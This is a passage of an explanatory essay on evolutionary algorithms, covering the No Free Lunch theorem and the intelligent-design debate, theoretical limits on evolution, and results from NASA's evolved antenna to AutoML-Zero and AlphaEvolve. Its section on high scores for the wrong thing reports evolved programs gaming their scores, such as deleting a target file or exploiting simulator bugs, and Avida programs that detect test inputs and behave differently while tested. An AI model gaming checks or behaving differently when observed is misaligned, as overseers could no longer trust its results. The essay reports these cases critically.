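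Real problems, by contrast, have structure. Moving one bend in a wing slightly usually changes the lift slightly, so the lift of one design helps predict the lift of similar designs. Wolpert and Macready accepted that the problems people face are never a fair sample of all possible problems, but added that this alone does not justify using any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to suit the problems' structure. An evolutionary algorithm needs similar genomes to have similar fitness, and it needs a series of small improvements to lead to a good solution. The theorem does not establish how often problems meet both conditions.

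### The dispute over smuggled information

William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used the theorem against Darwin. (Supporters of intelligent design hold that living things show signs of having been made by an intelligent agent.) Häggström reconstructs the argument of Dembski's 2002 book, *No Free Lunch*, in roughly these steps:

1. Blind search could never find the DNA of a complex animal. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 sequences up to the length of the human genome, and only a tiny share of them would produce anything so complex.
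2. By the No Free Lunch theorem, natural selection is no better than blind search on average.
3. So natural selection can only have succeeded if something had already fitted the fitness landscape to the search, or the search to the landscape.
4. The information needed for this must have come from an intelligence.

Applied to computers, the claim is that an evolutionary algorithm can find a target only if the programmer has already put the relevant information into the fitness function. *Claim CF011.2*, from the TalkOrigins Archive's catalogue of creationist claims and replies, summarises the argument this way.

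The argument fails at the second step. Häggström accepted that blind search could not have produced complex animals, but showed that the average in the theorem assumes a landscape where neighbouring points are unrelated. Life does not evolve on such a landscape. If it did, a child with one new mutation would be no more likely to survive than an animal built from random DNA. But every person is born with dozens of new mutations, and most people are healthy. Chemistry and physics usually make small changes to DNA produce small changes to a body, and selection can work on those changes without anybody having arranged them for that purpose.

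The TalkOrigins Archive instead replies that the theorem requires a fitness function that does not depend on the search, whereas living populations change their own environment. Populations do change their environment, but this is a weaker answer. Häggström says that his refutation, like Dembski's argument, extends to changing environments and to species that evolve together, so the main error is still the assumption about neighbours.

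One can still ask why the fitness landscapes of living things are so favourable. Häggström notes that Dembski got this question from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. It is a reasonable question about why matter behaves regularly, but it gives no reason to doubt that natural selection works in a world where matter does.

The claim about computer programs has more truth in it. OneMax takes about a thousand trials because the score is the number of correct bits. If only the string of all ones scored a point, the search would take about 10^30 trials. The whole difference comes from a fitness function written by somebody who already knew the answer. Most fitness functions contain less knowledge of the answer. A programmer can reward a robot for walking far without knowing how it should move its legs. But the programmer still supplies knowledge by choosing what to reward and how to encode a leg,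 and anyone reporting what an evolutionary algorithm achieved should count that knowledge as part of the work.

Some writers go further and use the theorem against evolved AI itself. In Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020), the programmer Jonathan Bartlett discusses a program that rediscovered several standard machine-learning methods by evolution. He argues that since no search is good at everything, the program's success on some problems gives no reason to expect success on larger and broader ones. This is a fair warning against extrapolating, but it doesn't show that intelligence can't evolve in a computer, because an intelligent system only needs to be good at the kinds of problems that occur in the real world. Human minds are also no better than blind search when averaged over all possible problems.

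The same article quotes Eric Holloway's comparison with word ladders, in which a player changes one letter at a time and every step must be a word. CAT becomes DOG by way of COT and COG, but no such route leads from TRANSMUTATION to PERAMBULATION. This is a better argument than the appeal to No Free Lunch, because a wide enough gap between working designs stops a search that moves by small steps. How far it applies depends on how often a small change to a working design produces another working design. Changing one letter of a long English word almost never produces another word, but most small changes to a working genome leave it working.

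### Bits per generation

Another way to measure the speed of evolution is by how much information a population can gain from selection in one generation. If the fitter half of the offspring survives, selection provides roughly one bit of information about each of them, equivalent to the answer to a yes-or-no question. This does not by itself show that a species can gain only about one bit of useful information per generation.

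The physicist David MacKay modelled the speed of evolutionary search in his 2003 textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones, as in OneMax. Each generation, the population produces twice as many offspring as it has members, and the fitter half survives. Selection can raise average fitness only if the offspring differ in fitness, so the speed of the search depends on where those differences come from.

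Without sex, the differences that selection acts on come from mutation. A higher mutation rate creates more of them, but once most bits are good, most mutations do harm, so it also lowers the average number of good bits before selection. At the best mutation rate, the average rises by about 1/(8δ) good bits per generation, where δ is the share of good bits minus one half. When three quarters of the bits are good, this is half a bit per generation.

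With sexual reproduction, each bit in a child's genome comes from one of its two parents, chosen at random for each bit. Siblings can then differ at many positions, but on average they have as many good bits as their parents. Selection can therefore act on large differences without first having to offset a loss of good bits. The gain is about 0.62 × √(G × p × (1 − p)) good bits per generation, where G is the genome's length and p is the share of good bits, so it grows with the square root of G.

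| Bits in the genome | Gain per generation without sex, at 75% good | Gain with sex, at 75% good | Generations from half good to all good, without sex | With sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 1,000 | 80 |
| 100 million | 0.5 | 2,700 | 100 million | 25,000 |

Biologists still dispute why sexual reproduction is so common, and MacKay's result gives one possible reason. It also shows that a limit of one bit per generation does not hold for sexual species. But his model is close to the best case for sex. Every bit contributes independently, so there are no gaps, and the population must be large enough to keep both versions of each bit in circulation until selection can sort them. Genes close together on a chromosome don't separate as freely as his bits do. In nature, survival also depends heavily on luck, which slows selection. The good bits he counts could affect digestion or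 disease as easily as intelligence.

### What can evolve in feasible time

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard University, asked which abilities can evolve in a realistic amount of time. In *Evolvability* (2009), he treated an organism as a rule that maps conditions to responses, such as when a cell should make a certain protein. Each set of conditions has an ideal response, and the organism's fitness is how well its responses match the ideal ones on average. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants, which are tested on a limited number of sets of conditions. A mutant that does measurably better than its parent replaces it. If none does, a mutant that does about as well replaces the parent.

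Valiant called a class of rules evolvable if some system of genomes and mutations always gets close to the ideal rule in a number of generations that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The population and the number of situations must stay within similar limits. He proved that some classes of simple rules are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common. One such class contains rules like "make the protein only if signals A, B and C are all present". Adding a missing signal to such a rule, or removing a wrong one, can bring it closer to the ideal.

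Evolutionary search cannot find parity rules efficiently. Suppose the ideal is to make a protein exactly when an odd number of signals from a certain list is present. If each of 100 possible signals is independently present half the time, a rule with even one signal wrong gives the right response half the time. All the wrong lists therefore do equally well, so selection can't guide the search toward the right one among 2^100 possibilities. But a computer program that can look at individual cases can treat each one as an equation, and usually needs only slightly more than 100 of them to work out the list.

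In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that a class of rules can evolve in Valiant's sense if and only if a program can learn it using only slightly inaccurate measurements of how closely each rule it proposes matches the ideal one on average. Such a program never sees which cases a rule got wrong. This makes precise one disadvantage of natural selection compared with an engineer, who can look at individual failures.

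Shulman and Bostrom found it hard to justify the step from "not hard for evolution" to "not hard for engineers". Within Valiant's model the step holds, because a computer can efficiently learn anything that evolves efficiently by simulating the process. But "not hard" is a weak standard here, since a process that took n^10 generations for n signals would count as efficient. With 100 signals, that is 10^20 generations, more than the number of seconds since life began.

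The model leaves out other things that matter for the evolution of brains. Its basic form has no sexual reproduction, and the ideal rule stays fixed, so there are no arms races. Feldman's proof also allows any system of mutations that suits the problem, including one that carries out an elaborate learning algorithm step by step, so it shows what some conceivable form of life could evolve. DNA may not mutate in such helpful ways. No one has shown which side of Feldman's boundary human intelligence falls on, because no one can write human intelligence down as a rule of the kind he studied.

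## What evolutionary algorithms have built

Since the early 1990s, engineers and scientists have run evolutionary algorithms on problems whose answers nobody knew, and have evolved antennas, circuits, simulated animals and small learning programs. In most of this work, the program changed its candidates at random, and only their scores gave the search a direction.

### An antenna for three satellites

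On 22 March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, with antennas shaped by an evolutionary algorithm. The method suits antennas well because engineers can calculate how a bent wire will radiate but can't easily work backwards from the radiation they want to the shape of the wire. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary design of an X-band antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission*, describe the especially awkward requirement for a wide beam of circularly polarised waves over a wide range of frequencies.

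The team used two algorithms. According to Hornby, Lohn and Linden, the genome in one was a tree of instructions for constructing the antenna, and in the other it was a list of real numbers. A simulator predicted how each candidate would radiate, and the fitness function compared the prediction with the mission's requirements. The team built the best antenna from each algorithm, and both outperformed one that the mission's contractor had designed by hand.

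A new launch vehicle then put the satellites into a much lower orbit, which changed the antenna requirements, as Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) explain in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna*. They had already evolved an antenna with four symmetrical arms for the old specification. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, says the algorithms needed only minimal changes, mostly to the fitness functions. In a statement carried by SpaceNews, NASA said the original design run took about 10 hours and the redesign less than a month, which is very quick for space hardware.

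The engineers supplied the simulator and the requirements, and decided in advance that the antenna would be a bent wire. Within those limits, the computer could try far more shapes than a person could. Its design beat one contractor's, but might not have beaten the best antenna a person could have made.

### A circuit that suited one chip

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved circuits directly on hardware. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic and wiring can be changed by loading a string of bits. Designers normally run such a chip with a clock, which keeps the signals in step and lets them ignore the exact speed of each component. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson left out the clock so that his algorithm could explore designs outside this convention. The computer loaded each candidate onto a real chip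 and measured what it did, rather than simulating it.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by giving a high output for one and a low output for the other. Each candidate was tested on several half-second bursts of each tone, and its score depended on how far apart its average outputs for the two tones were. The genome's 1,800 bits configured a 10-by-10 block of cells in one corner of the chip, allowing about 10^542 circuits. McDaniel's slides on the experiment, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, give the other settings: a population of 50, a crossover probability of 0.7, about 2.7 mutations per genome, and one unchanged copy of the best circuit in each generation. According to a trade article, *evolvable hardware*, the circuit worked well after 3,500 generations; other accounts give a slightly higher number.

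This success was surprising because the chip's components switch in billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, and the circuit had no clock or other timing component to measure the longer interval. It relied on physical details of the chip that designers usually try to suppress. Thompson found that he could fix many of the cells at a constant value without harming the circuit's performance. But some cells affected performance even though no wiring connected them to the working part of the circuit, probably through the power supply or electrical interference.

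These details vary between chips and even within one chip, so the same 1,800 bits worked less well when Thompson loaded them elsewhere. The fitness test had not rewarded circuits for working in other places. Thompson later got more robust circuits by testing each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, so the failure to transfer came from the test, not from evolution itself. However, robust circuits are harder to find and can't use some of the tricks that made the first one so compact. In a retrospective 25 years later, Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* reported no known mainstream use of evolvable hardware. Engineers do use the differences between chips to give each one its own identity code.

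### Koza's inventions and the Humies

John Koza, who established genetic programming, wanted it to produce results that people would accept as inventions. To evolve electrical circuits, he represented each candidate as a tree of instructions for growing a circuit from a simple starting wire by adding components and connections. A standard circuit simulator scored each circuit against a specification, such as which frequencies a filter should let through. Koza's populations often had hundreds of thousands of candidates, spread over a cluster of computers.

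Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, counted at least 76 results competitive with human work, in fields from circuits and antennas to lenses and quantum computing. An earlier list had 36 such results, of which 21 matched inventions already patented. Eleven of those infringed the patents, and ten did the same job in a different way. Two others were newly invented controllers that outperformed the tuning rules industry had used for most of the twentieth century.

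Patented inventions are a useful test of evolutionary algorithms because a patent examiner has already judged that they were not obvious. But reinventing a filter is easier than inventing one in one important respect, because somebody has already shown that ordinary components can meet the specification. The simulator also has to be accurate enough that a design that works in simulation will work when built, and circuit simulators are unusually accurate.

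Koza also sponsors the "Humies", awards given annually since 2004 for human-competitive results of evolutionary computation. Under the rules on GECCO's *Humies* page, an entry qualifies if it could be patented, deserves publication regardless of the method that produced it, beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem, or wins a competition against people or their programs. The 2024 gold medal, listed in GECCO's *Humies Awards*, went to evolved programs that pick out structures in biomedical images and that people can read and understand.

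In 2025 there were 15 entries and eight finalists. SIGEvolution's *Volume 18, Issue 3* (2025) describes the four winners:

| Award | Result | Starting material or source of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Policies for responding to COVID-19 that did better than those from experts or AI alone | 169 models that came from a contest between more than 100 expert teams |
| Silver | New optimization algorithms, some better than the leading ones on a five-dimensional benchmark | A GPT language model that writes and revises the algorithms |
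| Bronze | Electrode currents for cochlear implants, focused more tightly than by an existing method | Random changes to lists of numbers, scored on a simulation of the patient's inner ear |
| Bronze | Drug crystals that should be easier to press into tablets | Deep generative models combined with evolutionary optimization |

Only the cochlear implants resemble the ST5 antenna, and their tighter focus usually required more power. The other three started from knowledge that experts had written down or a neural network had learned. The 2026 Humies list has the same mixture. Its six finalists include evolved circuits for a quantum search algorithm, a reconstruction of the marine fossil record and ShinkaEvolve, in which a language model proposes the changes. The organisers have noticed the trend. Under the current rules, if an entry owes most of its success to deep learning, the judges assess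 only what it does with or for evolutionary computation.

### Simulated animals

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer artist and researcher, published films of creatures he had evolved in a simulated physical world. Their bodies were made of connected blocks, and small neural networks took input from sensors in the limbs and set the forces at the joints. Each creature's genome was a graph that described both its body and its neural networks. The genome could reuse parts, so one description of a leg could produce several legs. In a typical run, a population of 300 evolved for up to 100 generations, which took about three hours on a parallel supercomputer.

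Sims scored his virtual creatures on their speed on land or in water, how high they jumped, and how well they followed a light. In another version, pairs of creatures competed for a cube. Some creatures swam like snakes or paddled with flippers, although nobody had programmed those movements. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) calls the creatures some of the field's most iconic products.

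Sims's first walkers evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. He measured each creature's average speed over ten simulated seconds, and a falling tower moves fast. Some towers added a somersault to go further, so Sims had to let each creature collapse before he started measuring. His swimmers exploited a simulator error that gave free energy to any creature that twitched small body parts very quickly, and his jumpers threw themselves into the air by knocking two corners of the body together.

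### High scores for the wrong thing

Lehman and Clune's collection contains 32 stories, and the same thing happens in many of them:

| What the researchers wanted | What they scored | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| A creature that jumps | How high the block that started lowest got off the ground | A tall pole that tips over and swings its foot into the air |
| A repaired sorting program | Whether the numbers in the output were out of order | A program that always returns an empty list |
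| A program whose output matches a stored file | The difference between the two | A program that deletes the stored file |
| A program that uses little processor time | Processor time used | A program that sleeps forever |
| A good lens system | Optical performance | A system with one lens over 20 metres thick |
| A gentle way to stop a landing aircraft | Low force on the aircraft and pilot | A force so large that the computer recorded it as zero |
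| A network that learns which foods are poisonous | Correct choices about what to eat | A network that eats every second item, because food and poison alternated |

Selection favours these candidates because it acts only on the score. The lens's score did not measure whether a person would find the design sensible. Lehman and colleagues point out that experts leave such requirements out of a fitness function because they take them for granted, and that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. For example, a tower only has to be tall to fall fast, whereas a walker needs several limbs that move in the right order.

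Blind variation is much more likely to produce a solution that needs few mutations than one that needs many. Suppose a cheat needs two particular mutations, the intended solution needs five, and partial solutions score nothing. If each mutation occurs independently in one copy out of a thousand, the cheat appears about once in a million copies and the intended solution about once in 10^15. The cheat's descendants will fill the population long before the intended solution appears. A fast simulator lets the program test more candidates, but this also gives it millions of chances to land on conditions that the simulator's author never checked.

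The collection can't show how often this happens, because its organisers asked colleagues for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions. But they think a badly specified fitness function is probably the most common way evolution surprises researchers. Toffoli predicted this fault when he said that a fitness function for cameras must not reward things that merely look like cameras.

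The researchers usually repaired the fault once they noticed it. Faults were easy to notice when a creature fell over instead of walking, or when a lens was longer than a bus. A fault in a test of general intelligence would be harder to notice, because the test's writers would have to tell a candidate that understands from one that has found a pattern in the questions.

### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

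Sims and Koza gave each candidate a score. In Avida, a program for studying evolution, the candidates are small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space and processor time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to test whether mutation and selection can produce complicated abilities.

The chosen ability was EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs where they match. The programs had only one basic logical operation, so performing EQU required many instructions to work together. Each population could hold 3,600 programs, all descended from an ancestor that could copy itself but could not perform any logical functions. A program that performed any of nine logical functions ran faster and so reproduced faster, and harder functions increased its speed more.

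The researchers rewarded both EQU and eight simpler functions in 50 populations, and EQU evolved in 23 of them. In another 50, they rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved. Both groups had the same instructions and the same amount of computing, so the rewards for simpler functions explain the difference. No single simpler function was essential, since different populations reached EQU by different routes.

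The first programs to perform EQU differed from the original ancestor by many mutations, a good number of which were necessary for EQU. They differed from their parents by only one or two, so the last step can look like a leap. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* also reports that some mutations along the way were harmful when they first appeared, which shows that a population can cross at least a small dip in the fitness landscape.

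This experiment is some of the best evidence in the field, because the researchers ran a control and reported how many populations failed. It supports the Sussex group's advice to set graded tasks. But Lenski and colleagues could choose which functions to reward because they knew beforehand that EQU can be assembled from simpler logical functions, and nobody has a comparable list of the simpler abilities that lead to human intelligence.

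Lehman and colleagues also describe a different Avida experiment, run by Charles Ofria, a co-author. He wanted to stop the programs from improving their rate of reproduction, so he tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Rates stayed level for a while and then rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. When Ofria switched to random inputs, the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of the fast ones still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking each lineage in the real population and removing any program that reproduced faster than its ancestor had.

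### The brain that was never finished

The most ambitious project to evolve a brain was CAM-Brain, which Hugo de Garis began in 1993 at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto. He promised an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. CAM stands for cellular automata machine. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each following a simple rule that depends on its neighbours. De Garis planned to grow neural networks inside one. The genome would determine whether growth signals went straight, turned or branched as they spread through the grid, leaving connections behind them.

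De Garis planned to evolve the brain in small modules rather than as a whole. An evolutionary algorithm would produce each module in a block of 24 by 24 by 24 cells, with up to about a thousand neurons, and score it on how closely its output matched a target signal. People would decide what each module should do and how to connect the modules. Genobyte, a company in Colorado, built hardware from reconfigurable chips that, according to its designers, could evolve a module in about a second. By then the plan had shrunk to about 75 million neurons in some 64,000 modules, which would control a robot kitten.

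The hardware never ran a brain of the planned kind, and the kitten was never given one. De Garis moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that went bankrupt in 2001. He continued with smaller projects in the United States and China, but none came close to the original promise.

Bad luck with money and machinery explains part of this, but a deeper weakness was that the plan made modules very easy to evolve and left the rest of the work to people. Engineers had to write a fitness test for every type of module. If an engineer wrote one a day and no module were reused, 64,000 modules would take about 175 years. Somebody also had to know how to divide a kitten's behaviour into modules, which is the kind of design problem the Sussex group had hoped evolution would avoid. A module that matches its target signal in isolation may still be useless when connected to thousands of others.

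### Network architectures

Evolutionary algorithms got closer to mainstream AI when researchers began using them to design networks rather than to set the networks' weights. Around 2018 Esteban Real and others at Google evolved AmoebaNet, a family of networks that recognise images. The genome described a small pattern of operations and connections, called a cell, and every network was a stack of such cells. The population held 100 networks. At each step the program picked 25 at random, copied the best of them with one mutation, trained the copy by gradient descent, and removed the oldest network in the population. It trained about 20,000 networks in all, using 450 graphics processors for a week.

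A larger version of the best design matched or slightly exceeded the best networks at the time on the ImageNet benchmark. This result is one reason Clune is optimistic about automated architecture search. But people had supplied the operations, many of them sophisticated, and the plan for stacking the cells. Reinforcement learning reached about the same accuracy in the same search space, though more slowly than evolution.

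Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) later noted in *AutoML-Zero* that researchers had built these search spaces to be dense with good designs, so advanced search methods were often only marginally better than trying designs at random. In those cases, most of the credit belongs to whoever chose the space.

### Learning rules from empty programs

AutoML-Zero was an attempt to remove the expert's contribution. Its genome is a computer program with three parts, one that sets up the memory, one that makes predictions, and one that learns from the right answer. Every program starts out empty, and its instructions come from a list of 65 mathematical operations typically learned by the end of high school, excluding derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

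In the main experiment, 10,000 processes ran for five days, each with its own population of 100 to 1,000 programs, and occasionally exchanged programs. Mutation could add, remove or change an instruction, or rewrite a whole part of a program at random. Crossover did not help in early tests. A program's score was its accuracy at telling two kinds of tiny picture apart, such as two sorts of animal, after learning from examples. To save time, the researchers compressed each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256.

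In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program did better on new pairs of categories than a hand-designed two-layer neural network. Real and colleagues then tested the best evolved program on pictures of the original size. It got 84.06% right, compared with 82.22% for the hand-designed network and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. They had tuned both of those with as much computation as the whole search had used. The winning program added noise to its inputs, adjusted its weights by steps of a fixed length and summed the weights from every stage of training. Researchers had already invented versions of all three techniques.

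AutoML-Zero also gives direct evidence that selection helped. On a very simple task, only about one random program in ten million was acceptable, and evolution found acceptable programs five times as efficiently as random search. The advantage grew on harder tasks. When the data came from a small neural network, random search found no acceptable program, while an evolutionary run reproduced both the network and backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent. For that result, however, the researchers had restricted the instructions to those a two-layer network needs.

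The researchers acknowledge that they also divided the program into three parts, wrote the loop that alternates prediction with learning, and chose the tasks. Before testing an evolved program on new tasks, they sometimes had to work out by hand which of its constants mattered and separate them from the rest of the code. The search space could not express convolution, a standard technique in image recognition, and each extra layer in a network would have had to evolve from scratch. Even so, the result is remarkable for a search that began with empty programs. It recovered some machine learning techniques of the 1980s and a few later refinements, though on problems far easier than those of 2020.

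Most later projects do not start from empty programs. In 2023 Google researchers evolved Lion, a training rule for neural networks, from a population that began as copies of AdamW, the standard human-designed rule. Lion is simpler and uses less memory, but it did not replace hand-designed rules in general use. Real's later work, *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023), searches for programs that calculate mathematical functions, a narrower goal that can be scored exactly. It was a Humies finalist in 2026. Large language models are still based on the transformer, an architecture that people designed in 2017. Engineers use architecture search mainly to refine known designs, often for particular hardware. The most active projects now use a language model to propose changes, as AlphaEvolve does.

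### What the successes share

The searches differ by a factor of hundreds of millions in how many candidates they could try:

| Search | What the genome describes | Candidates tried | Time to score one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | 100 cells of a chip, in 1,800 bits | About 175,000 | About 5 seconds |
| Sims's creatures | A body and a small brain | Up to 30,000 per run | 10 simulated seconds |
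| AmoebaNet | The wiring of a small repeated cell | About 20,000 | Nearly 4 hours on one graphics processor |
| AutoML-Zero | A short program | Around 10 trillion | Less than a thousandth of a second |

(The last row assumes the slower of the two speeds that Real and colleagues report, and counts duplicates that the program recognised and did not have to test again.)

All of these genomes are small compared with a modern neural network. Where a small genome specifies a large network, as in AmoebaNet, gradient descent sets the weights. Each candidate can also be scored quickly enough to allow the number of trials the search needs. AutoML-Zero could begin with empty programs only because it tested thousands of candidates a second on each processor. If each candidate had to learn about the world for a week, as Byrnes expects of anything close to general intelligence, 10,000 machines could test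 about half a million candidates in a year. AutoML-Zero tried about 20 million times as many in five days.

In the successful cases, the scores are exact as well as easy to obtain. Physicists understand how wires radiate, so they can simulate antennas accurately, and a logical function is either right or wrong. Thompson tested his circuit on a physical chip, so evolution couldn't favor a design that worked only in a simulator. The encodings also let small changes to the genome produce small changes in the result, and they exclude most designs that would never work. Devising each encoding took expert knowledge.

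Published successes make evolutionary algorithms look better than they are, because researchers seldom write up a run that produced nothing and people enter the Humies only when they have a good result. A list of 76 good results is therefore little evidence of how often genetic programming fails on a new problem. A few studies that include failure counts are better evidence. In one, 27 of 50 Avida populations did not evolve EQU even with every intermediate reward in place, and in another, seven of 20 AutoML-Zero runs did not beat a simple network.

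### Why the attempts at intelligence fell short

The explanation most favorable to evolutionary algorithms is that they have lacked computing power. This fits AutoML-Zero, where improvements to the search helped at every scale the researchers tried. It fits the simulated creatures less well, because a single modern graphics processor is thousands of times as fast as the machine Sims used, yet the later projects in Lehman and Clune's collection were still evolving bodies that jump or crawl. In Avida, the populations without intermediate rewards failed even though they had as much computing power as the successful ones.

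A recent case supports this. Cognizant, a technology company, uses evolutionary search to fit computer models of the whole brain to data from individual people. These models have about 140 adjustable numbers and no usable gradient. In *GECCO 2026 Best Paper* (2026), the company says that spreading the search over many machines made it faster, but that it "still lacked direction". The researchers then let the search adjust the numbers in stages, following the brain's order from sensory regions to those involved in complex thought, and got models that worked better across different people. By the company's account of its own prize-winning work, the search needed human knowledge more than speed, even with a tiny genome.

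Poor environments explain more, because no amount of computing will select for an ability that doesn't affect the score. Sims's creatures lived for ten seconds in an almost empty world, where a better memory or a plan would not have raised their scores. In the poison experiment, the environment had a shortcut, and the networks that used it needed almost no internal structure. Richer worlds might fix this, which is why POET generates new ones as it runs. But richer worlds take more computing power to simulate and have more errors to exploit, which makes the scoring less reliable.

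Random mutation is a poor way to set millions of weights when a gradient is available, and AmoebaNet's designers didn't use it for that. It works much better on short programs and circuits, where there is no gradient to show which instruction to change. Because mutations are random, the search can make only limited use of what it has learned. A mutation is no more likely to help after a trillion trials than after one, unless the encoding has changed. AutoML-Zero's programs acquired a rule for learning from examples, but the search that produced them kept changing instructions at random.

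## Language models as the source of variation

Blind changes to a program's text mostly break it, as Holland observed of FORTRAN, but a large language model usually writes code that runs. In the 2020s researchers began using language models to make the mutations, while keeping the evolutionary loop of scoring and selection. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) gives Evolution through Large Models as an early example. In that project, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and others used a model trained on code to mutate programs that controlled simulated robots.

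### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind applied the method to mathematics with FunSearch. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch as an evolutionary procedure that pairs a trained language model with an evaluator. The model writes short programs, and the evaluator runs and scores them. Language models often make plausible but false statements, but a false idea does no lasting harm here because a program built on it scores badly. FunSearch's best-known result was a cap set, a set of points in a grid three points wide with no three in a line. One of its programs built a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the record had been 496.

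In 2025 Google DeepMind announced a more powerful successor, AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10 or 20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
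| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a better language model | None | Better results |

A person who wants to use AlphaEvolve first writes a scoring function and a complete but possibly very crude starting program, and marks the parts of the program that may change. They can also add instructions, equations or research papers. The system then repeats this loop:

1. **Choose a parent.** Take one program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
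2. **Write the prompt.** Put these programs into a request to the language model, with their scores and the user's background material.
3. **Propose a change.** The model replies with edits, each consisting of a block of existing code and the new code that should replace it.
4. **Score the child.** Apply the edits and run the new program through the scoring function. Easy tests come first, so a bad program fails before it uses much computing time.
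5. **Return it to the database.** Store the new program with its scores, so that it can become a parent or an inspiration later.

The original version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to supply an occasional better one. The database combines a quality-diversity algorithm, which keeps good programs of different kinds, with "islands", or separate populations. The model sees several programs in one prompt and can combine their ideas without a fixed crossover rule. The instructions in the prompts can also evolve, in a separate database.

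### What AlphaEvolve achieved in 2025

The most famous result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing time in AI. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the method taught in school needs 64 multiplications to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve produced a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they cannot be applied to blocks in this way to multiply larger matrices.

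AlphaEvolve found the 48 multiplications by evolving a program that searched for them using gradient descent. The starting program was a standard one, and 15 mutations changed how it chose its initial numbers, measured its error and added random noise. As with AmoebaNet, evolution improved the set-up for gradient descent. In all, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 sizes of matrix.

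Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In these problems, constructing a better example is enough to set a new record. Many of the improvements were small. In one problem, the best known bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one, the record in 11 dimensions rose from 592 to 593.

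The result with the clearest practical value was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processor is still free, which leaves the processor stranded. The evolved rule gives each available machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would need, and m is the share of its free memory. Higher scores are better. A machine on which the job would take half of each scores −3. If the job would take 20% of the processor and 80% of the memory, the score is −5.25, so the rule prefers the balanced fit. Google found that this recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. It had also considered a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but the formula performed better and engineers could read it.

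Outsiders can check the mathematical results much more easily than the industrial ones:

| Result | Before | With AlphaEvolve | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 | Yes, by researchers who rebuilt the method without complex numbers |
| Multiplying a 3-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-7 matrix | 66 multiplications | 63 | Yes, in the same way |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | Possible, because Google published the arrangement |
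| Sum of the radii of 26 circles packed in a unit square | 2.634 | 2.6358 | Other groups' programs later reached slightly higher values |
| Computing capacity recovered in data centres | None | 0.7% | No, Google's own measurement |
| Time to train Gemini | Not given | 1% less | No, Google's own measurement |

*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presents the work on matrices without complex numbers. A follow-up, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), gives a version with smaller rounding errors. These papers confirm Google's claim and make the method more useful.

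### Mathematics and business since then

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Tao, a leading mathematician, doesn't work for Google, but he and Gómez-Serrano had already suggested many of the problems in the first set and advised on how to state them. In the study, a good statement of the problem or a hint about a relevant theorem could determine whether the search found a better answer or got stuck.

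In March 2026 the system also improved some lower bounds on Ramsey numbers. A Ramsey number is the smallest group size that guarantees either a certain number of people who all know one another or a certain number who are all strangers to one another. When both of those numbers are three, the Ramsey number is six. Five people seated in a ring, each knowing only their two neighbours, show that five is too few. An example like this proves a lower bound, and a computer can check it even if finding it took an enormous search.

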